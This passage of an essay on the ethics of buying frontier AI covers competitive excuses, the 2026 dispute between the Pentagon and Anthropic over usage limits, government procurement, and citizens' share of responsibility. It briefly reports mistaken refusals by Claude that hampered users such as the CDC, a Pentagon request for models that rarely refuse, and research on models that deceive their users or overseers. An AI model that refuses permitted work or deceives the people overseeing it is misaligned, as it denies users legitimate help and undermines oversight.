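A translation agency might earn a profit of $400,000 a year while spending $200,000 on frontier AI. If giving up the AI would reduce its annual profit by $600,000, the agency would be left with a $200,000 loss, which is a serious threat. Its contribution to frontier AI is small, and its employees would suffer if it closed. Green notes that responsibilities to other people in a firm can sometimes even *require* a manager to go along with an undesirable practice. If the agency has tried cheaper models and they weren't good enough, it has a strong excuse and perhaps a justification. If it would fail even with frontier AI, the need to compete gives it no further excuse.

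A dominant retailer that earns $10 billion a year and spends $500 million on frontier AI is in a different position. Even if refusing cost it $1 billion a year, it would still earn $9 billion, and it contributes 2,500 times as much money as the agency. It can also afford to build its own tools. Its smaller rivals watch what it does, so its purchases put pressure on them, and buying less might relieve some of that pressure. In Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model, a monopolist doesn't automate too much, because it bears the whole loss of sales itself. The retailer could reply that dominant companies sometimes collapse quickly and that waiting for proof would be reckless. That might excuse buying enough AI to learn what it can do, but $500 million a year is far more than that requires.

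A tax office can't justify buying frontier AI by the need to keep up with competitors, because it has none. It may still have a good reason to buy, such as answering taxpayers' questions sooner or catching more fraud, but it has to show that these benefits are real. Unlike most public bodies, defence ministries have rivals, and the threat they face may be far worse than bankruptcy. They still have to show that the particular purchase reduces the threat and that nothing less dangerous would be enough.

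### When the benefits are enough

A buyer with a sufficiently good use for AI can justify the purchase without claiming that competitors forced it. Suppose a hospital pays $1 million a year for a frontier model that helps its doctors diagnose rare diseases, and this saves five patients' lives. American regulators commonly value preventing a death at more than $10 million, so the benefit is worth more than $50 million. At Dickens's mean of 87 cents per dollar, offsetting the purchase would cost $870,000. Even if the true harm were several times larger than that, the hospital would still have done much more good than harm.

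Not everyone who bears the risk of a hospital's AI purchase benefits from it. Most people accept a small risk from speeding ambulances because they might need one themselves, and a similar argument applies to AI that helps diagnose patients. The argument is weaker if the hospital treats only the rich, because most people who bear the risk could not be treated there.

This justification covers only the uses that produce the benefit, not the hospital's advertising copy, which may be on the same bill. The hospital should also check whether it needs a frontier model. Software for reading scans, for example, is often a specialised model trained by a medical company, and buying it may send little or no money to a frontier developer.

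Safety researchers have an even better answer to the question about alternatives, because they have to test the newest Claude or GPT model to find out whether it will deceive its users. They also usually spend little. Their work can help a developer sell its product, which is harmful if the tests are superficial and customers find them reassuring. But researchers who publish their failures as well as their successes give everyone else information that is hard to get any other way.

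### Supporting rules for everyone

A firm that excuses its conduct by the need to keep up with competitors implies that it would behave better if they did too. Thomas Hobbes, whom Green cites as a forerunner, thought that nobody has to follow a moral rule alone if doing so "procures his own certain ruin". But he also thought that people must still want the rule to be in force, and must obey it once they can be confident that others will.

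The two insurers have a selfish reason to agree with him. If a government charged each firm slightly more than $3 million for adopting AI, neither would gain by adopting, whatever the other did. Neither would adopt or pay the charge, and each would earn $10 million instead of $8 million. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas similarly favour a tax on automation, because each firm in their model would gain by breaking a voluntary agreement.

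Governments could remove the competitive pressure without taxing or banning customers' use of AI, by slowing all frontier developers equally. No buyer would then fall behind by waiting for the next model, since its rivals would be waiting too. A firm that says it buys only to keep up would lose very little by supporting such a rule, and if it opposes one, its excuse becomes harder to believe. The firm could have honest reasons for opposing a particular proposal, such as that foreign rivals would escape the rule or that valuable medical research would be delayed, but it should then be able to say which rule it would accept.

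How much support a firm owes depends on what it can do. The translation agency might answer a government consultation or sign a public letter. The retailer probably employs lobbyists, so it can reasonably do more. It should at least stop paying trade associations to oppose such rules.

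## Do customers push AI companies toward fewer restrictions and faster releases?

Customers influence developers through what they ask for as well as what they pay. A buyer that persuades a developer to drop a safeguard shares responsibility for the result, even if its payments are small. The clearest case of a customer pushing for fewer restrictions began in late 2025, when the US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, told Anthropic to let it use Claude for any lawful purpose.

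### The Pentagon's demand

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic had already relaxed many of its usual rules for military users, who could use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. Anthropic still prohibited its use for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" term into every contract for AI services.

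Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* says the company refused because it thought current models were too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons and would endanger soldiers and civilians, and because it thought mass surveillance of Americans violated their fundamental rights. Amodei also told officials that AI makes possible new kinds of surveillance that existing law doesn't address. If he is right, a promise to use Claude only lawfully gives Americans little protection from such surveillance.

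The Pentagon's main argument was that the armed forces, not a supplier, should decide how to use a tool within the law. Emil Michael, who led the negotiations, also warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues similarly that a supplier creates uncertainty for the military if it keeps control over lawful uses of an essential system. Commanders have good reason to worry about a tool that might refuse an order during a battle.

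But Anthropic's two exclusions were only written terms. According to the California court, nobody disputed that Anthropic could neither see what the military asked Claude nor change or shut down a model once the military had installed it. This lack of control weakens the Pentagon's case, but it also means the exclusions protected other people only if the Pentagon kept its word.

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that other suppliers had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept, or he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier whose products might endanger its systems. He warned that he might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the exclusions. The two threats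 were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that Claude was dangerous and the second that it was essential.

Anthropic refused on February 26. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. Anthropic received formal notice on March 4, the same day Michael emailed Amodei about a new draft of the contract and wrote that they were "very close".

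In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei replied that the designation could lawfully cover only the use of Claude in Pentagon contracts, and that most customers were therefore unaffected. He also offered to keep supplying the military at a nominal price while it moved to another developer.

### OpenAI's replacement deal

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon on February 27, the day Anthropic's deadline expired. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) says that the military may use its models "for all lawful purposes" but not to carry out mass domestic surveillance, direct autonomous weapons or make high-stakes automated decisions, such as giving citizens a "social credit" score.

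The contract's wording is narrower than this list suggests. For example, it bars the models from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control, so the ban might shrink if the Pentagon changed its policy. OpenAI says the contract refers to the rules as they stand today, so later changes won't weaken it. But the published sentence about human control gives no date for those rules, though the contract does date the Pentagon directive on testing such weapons.

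The original surveillance terms had a similar gap. In Fortune's *OpenAI’s Pentagon deal raises new questions about AI and mass surveillance* (2026), Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, notes that American agencies can lawfully buy personal information from data brokers. By analysing it with AI, they could conduct mass surveillance without breaking any law. On March 2, OpenAI and the Pentagon added a ban on deliberate surveillance of Americans, including with purchased data. The Pentagon also confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a separate agreement.

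The new terms cover only intentional surveillance. They may not prevent Claude from collecting more information about Americans than its user intended, which Anthropic had also worried about.

| | Anthropic's terms | OpenAI's terms after March 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | No independent direction of weapons where law or policy requires human control |
| Surveillance | No mass surveillance of Americans | No intentional domestic surveillance, including with purchased data |
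| Technical controls | Monitoring that could not block requests and whose results Anthropic could not see | OpenAI runs and updates its own safeguards, on cloud computers only |
| Staff | Anthropic answered the military's feedback and requests | OpenAI staff with security clearance take part |

OpenAI argues that its deal protects people better than Anthropic's original contract because it relies on technical controls as well as promises. The table partly supports this argument. Running models only in the cloud makes it hard to install them in a weapon that has to work without a connection, and OpenAI can at least try to detect misuse. Amodei called the arrangement "safety theater" in a leaked message to his staff, and later apologised for the message's tone. Outsiders can't judge how well the controls work on classified systems.

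The Pentagon therefore got the permission it had demanded, but if OpenAI's account is accurate, the model still had safeguards. The Pentagon could insist on that permission because it could turn to another supplier. OpenAI opposed the supply-chain designation of its rival and asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every developer.

### Two courts disagree

Anthropic sued in California and in Washington, D.C. on March 9 because Hegseth had used two different laws. The California judge, Rita Lin, suspended the government's measures on March 26. In Washington, the appeals court refused on April 8 to suspend the designation under the other law while it considered the case. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that the appeals judges saw a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company and did not want to manage military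 purchases during a conflict.

On August 27, Lin ruled mostly for Anthropic. She found that the government had violated the company's right to free speech by punishing it for criticising the government in public, and had given it no fair chance to respond beforehand. The law at issue in California covers the risk that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a system, and she found no evidence that Anthropic would do so. The Pentagon also changed its explanation during the case. It first warned that Anthropic might switch Claude off during an operation, and later said the real danger was a future version that Anthropic had secretly altered.

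The Washington court ruled the other way on September 25, by two votes to one. The law it applied covers the risk that "any person" will manipulate a product so as to deny its function, and the majority held that no bad motive was necessary. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority as saying that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and the military can't use the old version forever. The majority also thought Hegseth had excluded the company for refusing a contract term, not for its views on regulation.

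Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority took seriously the risk that an overly constrained model could shut down and cause a military operation to fail. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" as requiring deception or subversion, and an openly stated restriction involves neither. She also warned that any company replacing Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

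For other developers, the most important point in the dispute is the difference between dropping a supplier and declaring it a security risk. Both judges in the majority and Lin accepted that the Pentagon, like any customer, may choose a supplier with fewer restrictions. But a customer that can also declare a developer a security risk threatens the developer's sales to others, so the developer may give up a restriction it would have kept if only one contract were at stake.

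On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave officials "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse predicted that it would probably agree to rehear the case because it had overturned similar rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work on them, but Lin's ruling blocks the wider ban across federal agencies and the order that contractors stop dealing with Anthropic altogether.

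### How private customers reacted

More than a hundred enterprise customers contacted Anthropic to express fear, confusion or doubt about working with it. One partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year replaced Claude with a competitor's model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration, a civilian agency. In a court declaration, an Anthropic executive said that one customer had paused talks on a $15 million deal and that two financial firms would not agree to deals worth a combined $80 million unless they could cancel at will.

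These figures come from Anthropic, which had to show the court that the government had harmed it. The three deals add up to $95 million, or about 0.3% of what the company took in between January and September. But Anthropic feared that if the measures stayed in force, it would lose between half and all of its revenue from defence-related customers, and several billion dollars of its 2026 revenue.

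Anthropic's sales instead kept growing rapidly, which suggests that a developer can refuse a powerful customer and still prosper. But the California court had suspended the measures after only a month, and Lin rejected the argument that this growth showed Anthropic had suffered no harm. Nobody knows how many customers would have left if the ban on contractors had lasted.

The financial firms' demand for a right to cancel suggests that they feared losing a supplier or falling out with the government. None of the three deals is evidence that a bank wanted Claude to control weapons or conduct surveillance. The firms' caution could still push a developer to drop a safeguard, because the safeguard had become a commercial risk for all of the developer's customers. There was also some pressure in the other direction, as trade associations representing government contractors told Lin that their members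 feared similar treatment, and some consumers boycotted OpenAI over its deal.

### A standard contract for the whole government

In March 2026, shortly after Hegseth announced the designation, the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for much of the US government, published a draft contract clause that would have overridden suppliers' usage policies. *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) would have required officials to include the clause in every GSA contract for AI capabilities. The clause would have given the government a licence to use a supplier's AI "for any lawful Government purpose" during the contract. Hegseth had already ordered a similar term for all Pentagon AI contracts, and the draft would have extended this approach to suppliers of civilian agencies such as tax offices and health departments.

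GSA eased its proposed AI contract clause after suppliers objected. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) explains that the June version pulled back from the sweeping licence, protected trade secrets, and required GSA to give a supplier written notice and time to fix a breach before ending its contract. That version also replaced a ban on foreign AI components with a preference for language models from American companies. PilieroMazza, another law firm, notes that the new version applied only where a large language model would process government data, but imposed more detailed obligations on the suppliers it covered.

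In August, Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia still objected to parts of GSA's revised AI clause, including the possible exclusion of open-source AI and rules on "unbiased AI principles" (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). On October 1, Will (2026) reported in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that GSA had since issued a final version, which incorporated some of the public comments. It took effect on October 19 (Robles, 2026, *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*). GSA adopted it as a deviation from its usual rules, with formal rulemaking to follow, so the terms could change again.

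The episode shows that suppliers have leverage too. GSA needed companies to keep selling to it, and they objected together. However, their success doesn't show that they would all have defended a safety restriction. A company may oppose an unlimited licence mainly to protect its trade secrets or charge more for additional uses.

### Refusals and trusted customers

Commercial customers seldom want a model for military use, but its safeguards can still interfere with their work. In 2025, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its requests. Anthropic worked with the agency and its partners so that the CDC could use Claude for its work. An agency that studies dangerous diseases will ask questions that would be alarming from a stranger, so a complaint about refusals can be reasonable.

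Such complaints matter to a developer because mistaken refusals can waste a lot of a customer's time. Suppose a security company's staff make 10,000 requests a day, and a filter wrongly blocks 2% of them. If an employee loses ten minutes each time, the company loses about 33 hours of work a day. It will probably ask the developer for a weaker filter or try a competitor, and the people whom the filter protects from cyberattacks aren't consulted.

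When customers want fewer restrictions, a developer can weaken its filters for everyone or only for customers it has checked. Anthropic has often taken the second approach. In November 2026 it released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which are the same model with different safeguards. Anyone can buy Fable, which has strong protections against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, while organisations in cybersecurity and biomedical research can apply for Mythos. Anthropic also has a Cyber Verification Program, which gives qualifying security professionals advanced capabilities and weaker blocking filters.

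This is clearly better than removing safeguards for all customers, and defenders do need to find weaknesses before attackers. But a vetted company can have a dishonest employee, and someone can steal its password. Anthropic estimated that 5–7% of its revenue came from customers breaking its policy or terms, which shows how hard it is to control who uses a model and how. Many of those violations may have had nothing to do with safety, though. Each approval adds people who could misuse the model, but it also brings in money, so the developer has a financial reason to approve too many customers.

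### Safety for the customer and for everyone else

Businesses also pay for safeguards. A bank wants a model that gives accurate answers, keeps the bank's data secret and doesn't delete its files. The Pentagon spent 18 months vetting Anthropic before allowing it to support secret projects. The military and its cloud providers also compared each new Claude model's answers with those of people and other models before using it. A developer that ignored such demands would lose sales, however capable its models were.

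Customers' demand for reliability mostly protects the customers themselves, as Anthropic's two exclusions, autonomous weapons and surveillance, illustrate. An unreliable autonomous weapon may kill the soldiers using it, so the military has its own reason to want better testing, which tends to reduce that danger. A surveillance system harms the people it watches even when it works perfectly, and a more reliable model makes the system more effective, which may increase the harm.

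Some safety work helps both customers and the public. If a developer finds out why its model lies to users, it may learn how to prevent a more capable model from deceiving the people who oversee it. A bank that insists on protection against hackers may also make it harder for criminals to steal the model. But customers have little commercial reason to pay for safeguards that almost entirely benefit other people, such as tests of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon.

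Suppose a safeguard prevents an average of $100 million of harm a year and costs each of a developer's 1,000 customers $20,000 a year in lost work. The total cost is $20 million, far less than the harm prevented. But if each customer would suffer only 0.01% of the harm, the safeguard spares it $10,000 a year, so it would be $10,000 better off without the safeguard. Even if all 1,000 customers decided together, they would save $20 million by removing the safeguard and suffer only $10 million more harm. The other $90 million of harm would fall on people who aren't customers.

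Amodei reports that some customers take an interest in responsible practices, and a company may value its reputation or care about other people. But organisations mostly ask about their own interests before signing, and Spellbook's move from Anthropic towards OpenAI was also commercial. A customer that asks only about accuracy, security and price shouldn't assume it has also encouraged the developer to protect everyone else.

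Customers sometimes see a safeguard as a fault. To the Pentagon, a model that refused an order was unreliable. A hospital could have the same complaint about a refusal during an emergency. But a developer can sometimes make a model more predictable without weakening its safeguards, by stating clearly what the model will refuse and letting the customer test it before relying on it.

### The pace of releases

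Customers reward new models quickly, and new models were one reason OpenAI grew in the third quarter of 2026. Even if no customer asks for faster releases, a developer whose customers can switch suppliers in a few weeks has a strong reason to release a better model before its rivals do.

The US government's behaviour shows how strongly a new model can attract customers. In April 2026, weeks after Trump had ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, the company began offering its new model, Mythos, for defensive cybersecurity. Senior White House officials discussed working together on it. According to news reports cited by the California court, the National Security Agency and NASA began using it. Anthropic briefed officials before giving anyone outside the company access, so demand did not force it to sell Mythos to everybody at once.

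Frequent releases are also a nuisance for buyers, because a new model may be better on average but worse at the one task a company depends on. A bank that needs six weeks to test each model would spend three-quarters of the year testing if a new one arrived every eight weeks. Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, argues that buyers need to know when a developer will withdraw a model and also need a chance to test its replacement. The final GSA clause includes notice of model changes, access to the successor, and testing by the buyer.

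Some customers want a slower pace, but mainly for themselves. A developer can satisfy a bank, for example, by keeping the old model on sale for another year while it trains the next one as fast as before. Slower adoption may delay some of the new model's revenue, which slightly weakens the incentive to move fast, but it does much less to give the developer's safety researchers more time. To give them that time, the bank would have to ask the developer to finish its safety tests before releasing a model to anyone, and accept that a rival's model might be better in the meantime.

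## Do citizens share responsibility for what their government buys?

When the Pentagon buys a frontier model, it spends public money and acts in the name of some 340 million Americans, most of whom have never heard of the contract. If the purchase is wrong, those Americans may share responsibility for it. The stakes depend on what governments buy, and they have paid developers far less than one would think from the headlines.

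### What governments have bought

The best-known purchases are the Pentagon's awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI in the summer of 2025. Its AI office, the CDAO (2025), announced awards of up to $200 million each. Breaking Defense (2025) noted that the four would total $800 million only if the Pentagon took up every option, which wasn't guaranteed.

A better guide is the amount the government has "obligated", or legally committed to pay. The contract database HigherGov shows that the Pentagon obligated $1,999,998 to OpenAI at the start, 1% of the ceiling, and had added one dollar by the end of March 2026. EnvZone's *Google Public Sector Lands $200M DOD Contract to Develop Frontier AI* (2025) and HigherGov give the same opening amount for Anthropic and Google.

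| US purchase | Date | Announced value | Legally committed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, defence prototypes | June 2025 | Up to $200 million | $2.0 million by March 2026 |
| Anthropic, defence prototypes | July 2025 | Up to $200 million | $2.0 million by August 2025 |
| Google, defence prototypes | July 2025 | Up to $200 million | $2.0 million at signing |
| ChatGPT for federal agencies | August 2025 | $1 per agency | $1 for each agency that joins |
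| Claude for all three branches of government | August 2025 | $1 | $1 |
| OpenAI, US Cyber Command | October 2025 | $3.5 million | $3.5 million |
| ChatGPT for federal, state, local and tribal governments | October 2026 | Half the usual price | Nothing until they use it |

The Cyber Command contract, also listed by HigherGov, committed more money to OpenAI than OpenAI's $200 million award had. The two commitments total $5.5 million, which OpenAI earned about every 75 minutes in the third quarter of 2026. Some of that money may not have been paid yet, and the true total could be higher because classified orders may never appear in a public database.

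The civilian deals brought in almost nothing at first. GSA, the federal purchasing agency, offered ChatGPT for $1 per agency (GSA, 2025) and announced Claude at the same price a few days later (GSA, 2025). If all 441 federal agencies had taken the first offer, OpenAI would have received $441. Gemini still costs an agency 47 cents and Grok 42 cents until early 2027, according to GSA's *Buy SI* (SI stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI).

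These prices worked as free trials. OpenAI and Anthropic now charge for ChatGPT and Claude by use, at discounts of 50% and 40%. OpenAI reports that more than a million government employees already have ChatGPT and that about 23 million public workers are now eligible. If a million workers each used an average of $10 a month after the discount, OpenAI would earn $120 million a year, or 0.3% of its annualized third-quarter revenue. All 23 million would bring in $2.8 billion, or about 7%. Governments could therefore become important funders, though they aren't yet.

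The value of the largest deals since 2025 is hard to determine. In April 2026 Google amended its Pentagon contract to allow classified work, but many details were unclear, according to Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). In May the War Department announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, to run AI on classified networks. The same month it awarded Scale AI $500 million, five times the value of an earlier deal, according to Bloomberg's *Meta-Backed Scale AI Wins $500 Million Defense Department Deal* (2026). Meta has invested in Scale, but Scale doesn't train frontier models.

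Much larger totals for "government AI" are misleading for the same reason. *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?* (Denford, Dawson and Desouza, 2026) found that US federal contracts that mention AI in their descriptions could be worth up to $91.8 billion, nearly all of it in defence, but that the government had obligated only $7.2 billion. *Federal AI Spending in 2026* (Dawson, Denford and Desouza) lists Palantir and Booz Allen Hamilton among the firms with the most contract value. These firms may pass some of the money on to frontier developers, but nobody has published how much.

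Other governments buy AI too. Britain's Ministry of Defence signed a £400 million contract with Google Cloud in September 2025, mainly for secure computing and data analysis, so Google's AI models may account for little of it. The following month the Ministry of Justice arranged access to ChatGPT for 2,500 staff. In January 2026 the French armed forces ministry announced a framework agreement with Mistral, a French developer whose models generally trail the best American ones. A framework agreement sets the terms for later orders, so the ministry may end up paying Mistral a lot or very little.

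### Influence beyond the money

A developer that sells its product to a government for $1 presumably expects something else in return. One benefit is the government's implicit endorsement. A bank unsure whether a model is secure enough for its records may be reassured that the military uses it. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) announced that ChatGPT would join a Pentagon platform with 3 million users, many of whom will later take their habits to private employers.

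Governments can also give developers help that doesn't appear in the price. In *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, Biddle (2026) describes more than 400 pages of contract documents that The Intercept, an investigative news site, obtained by suing the Pentagon. All four 2025 awards provide for a two-way exchange of information. An amendment to OpenAI's award also places company engineers with the armed forces, where they can learn what a demanding customer needs.

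Terms spread from one contract to others. After the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over permitted uses, Google agreed to "all lawful use" in a contract that was reportedly more permissive than OpenAI's, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026). GSA included its own AI conditions in the new ChatGPT agreement and opened the agreement to state, local and tribal governments, so a county that orders through it gets the conditions that federal officials negotiated.

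Above all, governments can regulate the companies they buy from. Axios reports that Congress is far from passing rules on military AI, while the Pentagon keeps signing contracts. *From governance to execution in federal AI policy* (Denford, Dawson and Desouza, 2026) finds that the Biden administration put risk management at the centre of its AI policy, whereas the Trump administration treats it as a way to support faster adoption.

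Buying models can make regulation harder, because an agency that relies on one has a reason to oppose rules that might delay the next. The Pentagon's 2025 contracts also have developers forecast the dangers of future models. In the AI Now Institute's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, the institute's chief scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, calls this a conflict of interest and recommends independent assessment. Officials do need developers' knowledge, and using a model may teach them what to regulate, but they also need advice from people with no financial stake in the matter.

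If citizens share responsibility for what their government does about AI, its failure to regulate probably matters more than a few million dollars of purchases.

### Blame and costs

A nurse in Ohio who pays her taxes, votes in every election and opposes these contracts might be responsible for them in two ways. She might be to blame, which means she has done something wrong and ought to feel guilty, or she might only be liable, which means she has to help pay for putting the wrong right. Germany still compensates survivors of Nazi persecution, and a German born in 1990 contributes through her taxes although she is not to blame.

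In *Collective Responsibility and the State* (2011), the philosopher Anna Stilz defends this second kind of responsibility. People need a state to secure their rights by settling who owns what and protecting the weak from the strong. A democratic state that does this reasonably well acts with its citizens' authority, whether or not they agree with each decision. The nurse therefore owes a share of the costs if the contracts turn out to be wrong. Her opposition protects her from blame, but she still owes her share because she couldn't have a state that acted only when she agreed.

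Eric Beerbohm goes further in *In Our Name* (2012), where he regards citizens of a democracy as co-authors of its laws, so they can be complicit in injustices that the laws produce. On this view, the nurse distances herself from the contracts if she speaks and votes against them, but remains a partner in the decision if she disapproves in silence. The theory fits AI purchases less well than laws, because officials sign the contracts and Congress doesn't vote on each one. The nurse is closer to being a co-author of the defence budget, or of the decision to leave military AI without special rules.

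Like Christopher Kutz's account of complicity, Avia Pasternak's *Responsible Citizens, Irresponsible States* (2021) bases responsibility on whether people mean to play their part in something they do together. Someone who votes, obeys the law and thinks of the state as her own takes part in it intentionally, even when she dislikes a policy. A violinist who hates one piece in a concert is still performing with the orchestra. The nurse would therefore have to accept a share of the costs, but a member of a persecuted minority who takes part only because she can't escape the state would not.

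Holly Lawford-Smith denies that ordinary citizens are culpable at all. In *Not In Their Name* (2019), she argues that the state, as an agent, consists of the government and the people who work for it. Citizens choose some of its members but don't deliberate with them or carry out their plans. On this view, the blame for a reckless contract would fall on the officials who negotiated it and the leaders who instructed them. The nurse would be an outsider, though a colleague who left nursing to buy software for the Pentagon would not.

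Lawford-Smith's view is the most convincing about blame. The nurse didn't choose the supplier, see the terms or control anyone who did, and it seems harsh to call her a wrongdoer just because she could have protested more. But that view doesn't settle who should pay. A state that owes compensation can get the money only by taxing people, borrowing against future taxes or cutting services, and all of these fall on citizens who did nothing wrong. Stilz and Pasternak argue that this can be fair, for reasons that don't require the nurse to be guilty.

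For now, her share would be small. Americans file roughly 160 million individual tax returns a year, so even the full $800 million comes to about $5 per return. Offsetting that would cost $4.35 at Michael Dickens's mean estimate of 87 cents per dollar. If a government's choices contributed to a catastrophe, its citizens could owe far more, and they might owe much of it to foreigners who had no vote.

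### Taxes, secrecy and single votes

The nurse can point out that she has to pay her taxes. If she withheld $5 in protest, the government would collect it with a penalty and buy the same models. Lepora and Goodin's definition of complicity requires a voluntary contribution, so her taxes don't make her complicit in the way a company's payments to OpenAI might. This argument is much weaker against Stilz, whose theory doesn't rely on consent to each tax. For Pasternak, the question is whether the nurse would willingly play her part in the state anyway, and most people who complain about their taxes probably would.

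Secrecy gives citizens a good defence against blame for the details of the Pentagon's AI contracts. The Intercept had to sue for the contracts, and the Pentagon blacked out much of what it released, including all of a section on "System Oversight" in OpenAI's amended agreement. Another document described models for national security with "minimal refusal rates". The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) reports that a government lawyer confirmed this was the signed version, withdrew the confirmation hours later, and said days afterwards that it wasn't final. OpenAI says it rejected the wording, but outsiders can't check because the Pentagon blacked out the text of the corresponding section in the later version.

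Voters can hardly be expected to know how their government uses AI products when even the developers may not know. Biddle reports that when Bloomberg asked Amodei whether Anthropic's tools had played a part in an airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, he said he didn't know.

But the contracts' existence, their ceilings and GSA's prices are all public. Citizens know enough to ask what safeguards their government requires, and they can object to the secrecy itself. Some secrecy may be justified, since an enemy could exploit the details of a military system, but that does not justify hiding how much the government has paid. Secrecy also does not remove citizens' liability for costs, just as shareholders lose money when a company has to pay for a fraud that its managers hid from them.

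A single vote changes little, and it is even less precise than a purchase. A company can cancel its AI contract and keep its others, but a voter who picks a candidate for their views on AI also gets their views on taxes, abortion and war. The earlier replies about small chances and joint contributions still apply, but few people could reasonably let AI procurement decide their vote for president.

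Citizens have a better chance of influencing local purchases. Cities, counties and school districts can now buy frontier AI through the same federal deals, and a council may decide after hearing from only a handful of residents. If 20 people attend a meeting, one well-prepared question about the supplier is much more likely to have an effect than one vote among 150 million. Local contracts are smaller than federal ones, but councils can copy the conditions that other councils set for suppliers.

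### What a citizen could reasonably do

It would be unreasonable to ask the nurse to emigrate or refuse to pay her taxes, because she would suffer badly and the contracts would continue. It is reasonable to expect her to learn roughly what her government buys, give AI policy some weight when she votes, and occasionally write to her representative. She would probably do better to ask for regulation of all developers than for the cancellation of one Pentagon contract, which a rival developer could take over.

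Citizens could reasonably make a second request, that their government publish what it has paid each developer, including through resellers, and the safety conditions it set, with exceptions for real military secrets. This would help other citizens judge the spending. People with legal or technical skills can do more. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology helped The Intercept obtain the Pentagon documents, and others can submit comments when GSA's AI clause goes through formal rulemaking.

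Citizens who work for the government have a stronger duty, particularly those who choose suppliers or write contracts. Even ordinary public employees now have some influence over spending. When ChatGPT cost an agency $1, how often employees used it made no difference to OpenAI's income. Under the new agreement, each use adds to the bill, so an employee who gives a long, pointless task to the most expensive model is spending taxpayers' money on the AI race.

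## Is it better to buy from the safest company or from none?

A company worried about the AI race could move its AI spending to the developer it trusts most. Supporters of this approach think money should reward the most careful developer. They argue that more revenue gives that developer more influence over governments and the rest of the industry, and that its rivals have to match its safety practices or lose customers. Others think the company should pay no frontier developer. In their view, even the most careful one builds more capable models as fast as it can, and its rivals speed up to keep pace.

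Even when both sides agree on which developer is the most careful, they disagree about whether its extra influence does more good than its extra speed does harm.

### A simple model

Let h be the net harm of paying a developer one dollar. It equals the harm that the dollar does by speeding up AI, minus the good it does by giving that developer more influence. Moving s dollars from developer A to developer B avoids s·h_A of harm and causes s·h_B, so the gain is

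s(h_A − h_B)

Withholding the money gains s·h_A, so switching beats withholding on these grounds only if h_B is negative, meaning B's extra influence does more good than its extra speed does harm.

Suppose a company spends $10 million a year with developer A. A dollar paid to either A or B does 80 cents of harm by speeding up AI, a little less than Michael Dickens's mean offset of 87 cents. A's influence does 10 cents of good per dollar and B's does 40 cents, so h_A is 70 cents and h_B is 40 cents. Moving the contract to B reduces the harm by $3 million a year, while withholding the money reduces it by $7 million. B's influence would have to do more than 80 cents of good per dollar for switching to be better than withholding the money.

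A customer who leaves developer A takes the same money away from it whether they switch to another developer or buy from none. A customer appalled by A's behaviour therefore has a reason to leave, but needs a separate reason to pay another developer.

The example assumes that a dollar speeds up AI equally wherever it goes, which is probably wrong. Google depends less on its AI customers than Anthropic or OpenAI does, so a dollar paid to Google may do less to speed up research. If that dollar did 30 cents of harm and 5 cents of good, Google's h would be 25 cents, lower than B's. A company that moved $10 million from Google to B, the more careful developer, would increase the net harm by $1.5 million.

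Developers also grow at different speeds. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, estimates that OpenAI's revenue has been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. Someone who switches from ChatGPT to Claude may therefore be moving money to the company that will use it to expand faster. But Anthropic's revenue grew 47% in the third quarter, which would amount to less than fivefold over a year, so the difference may be shrinking.

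### Adding the value of the product

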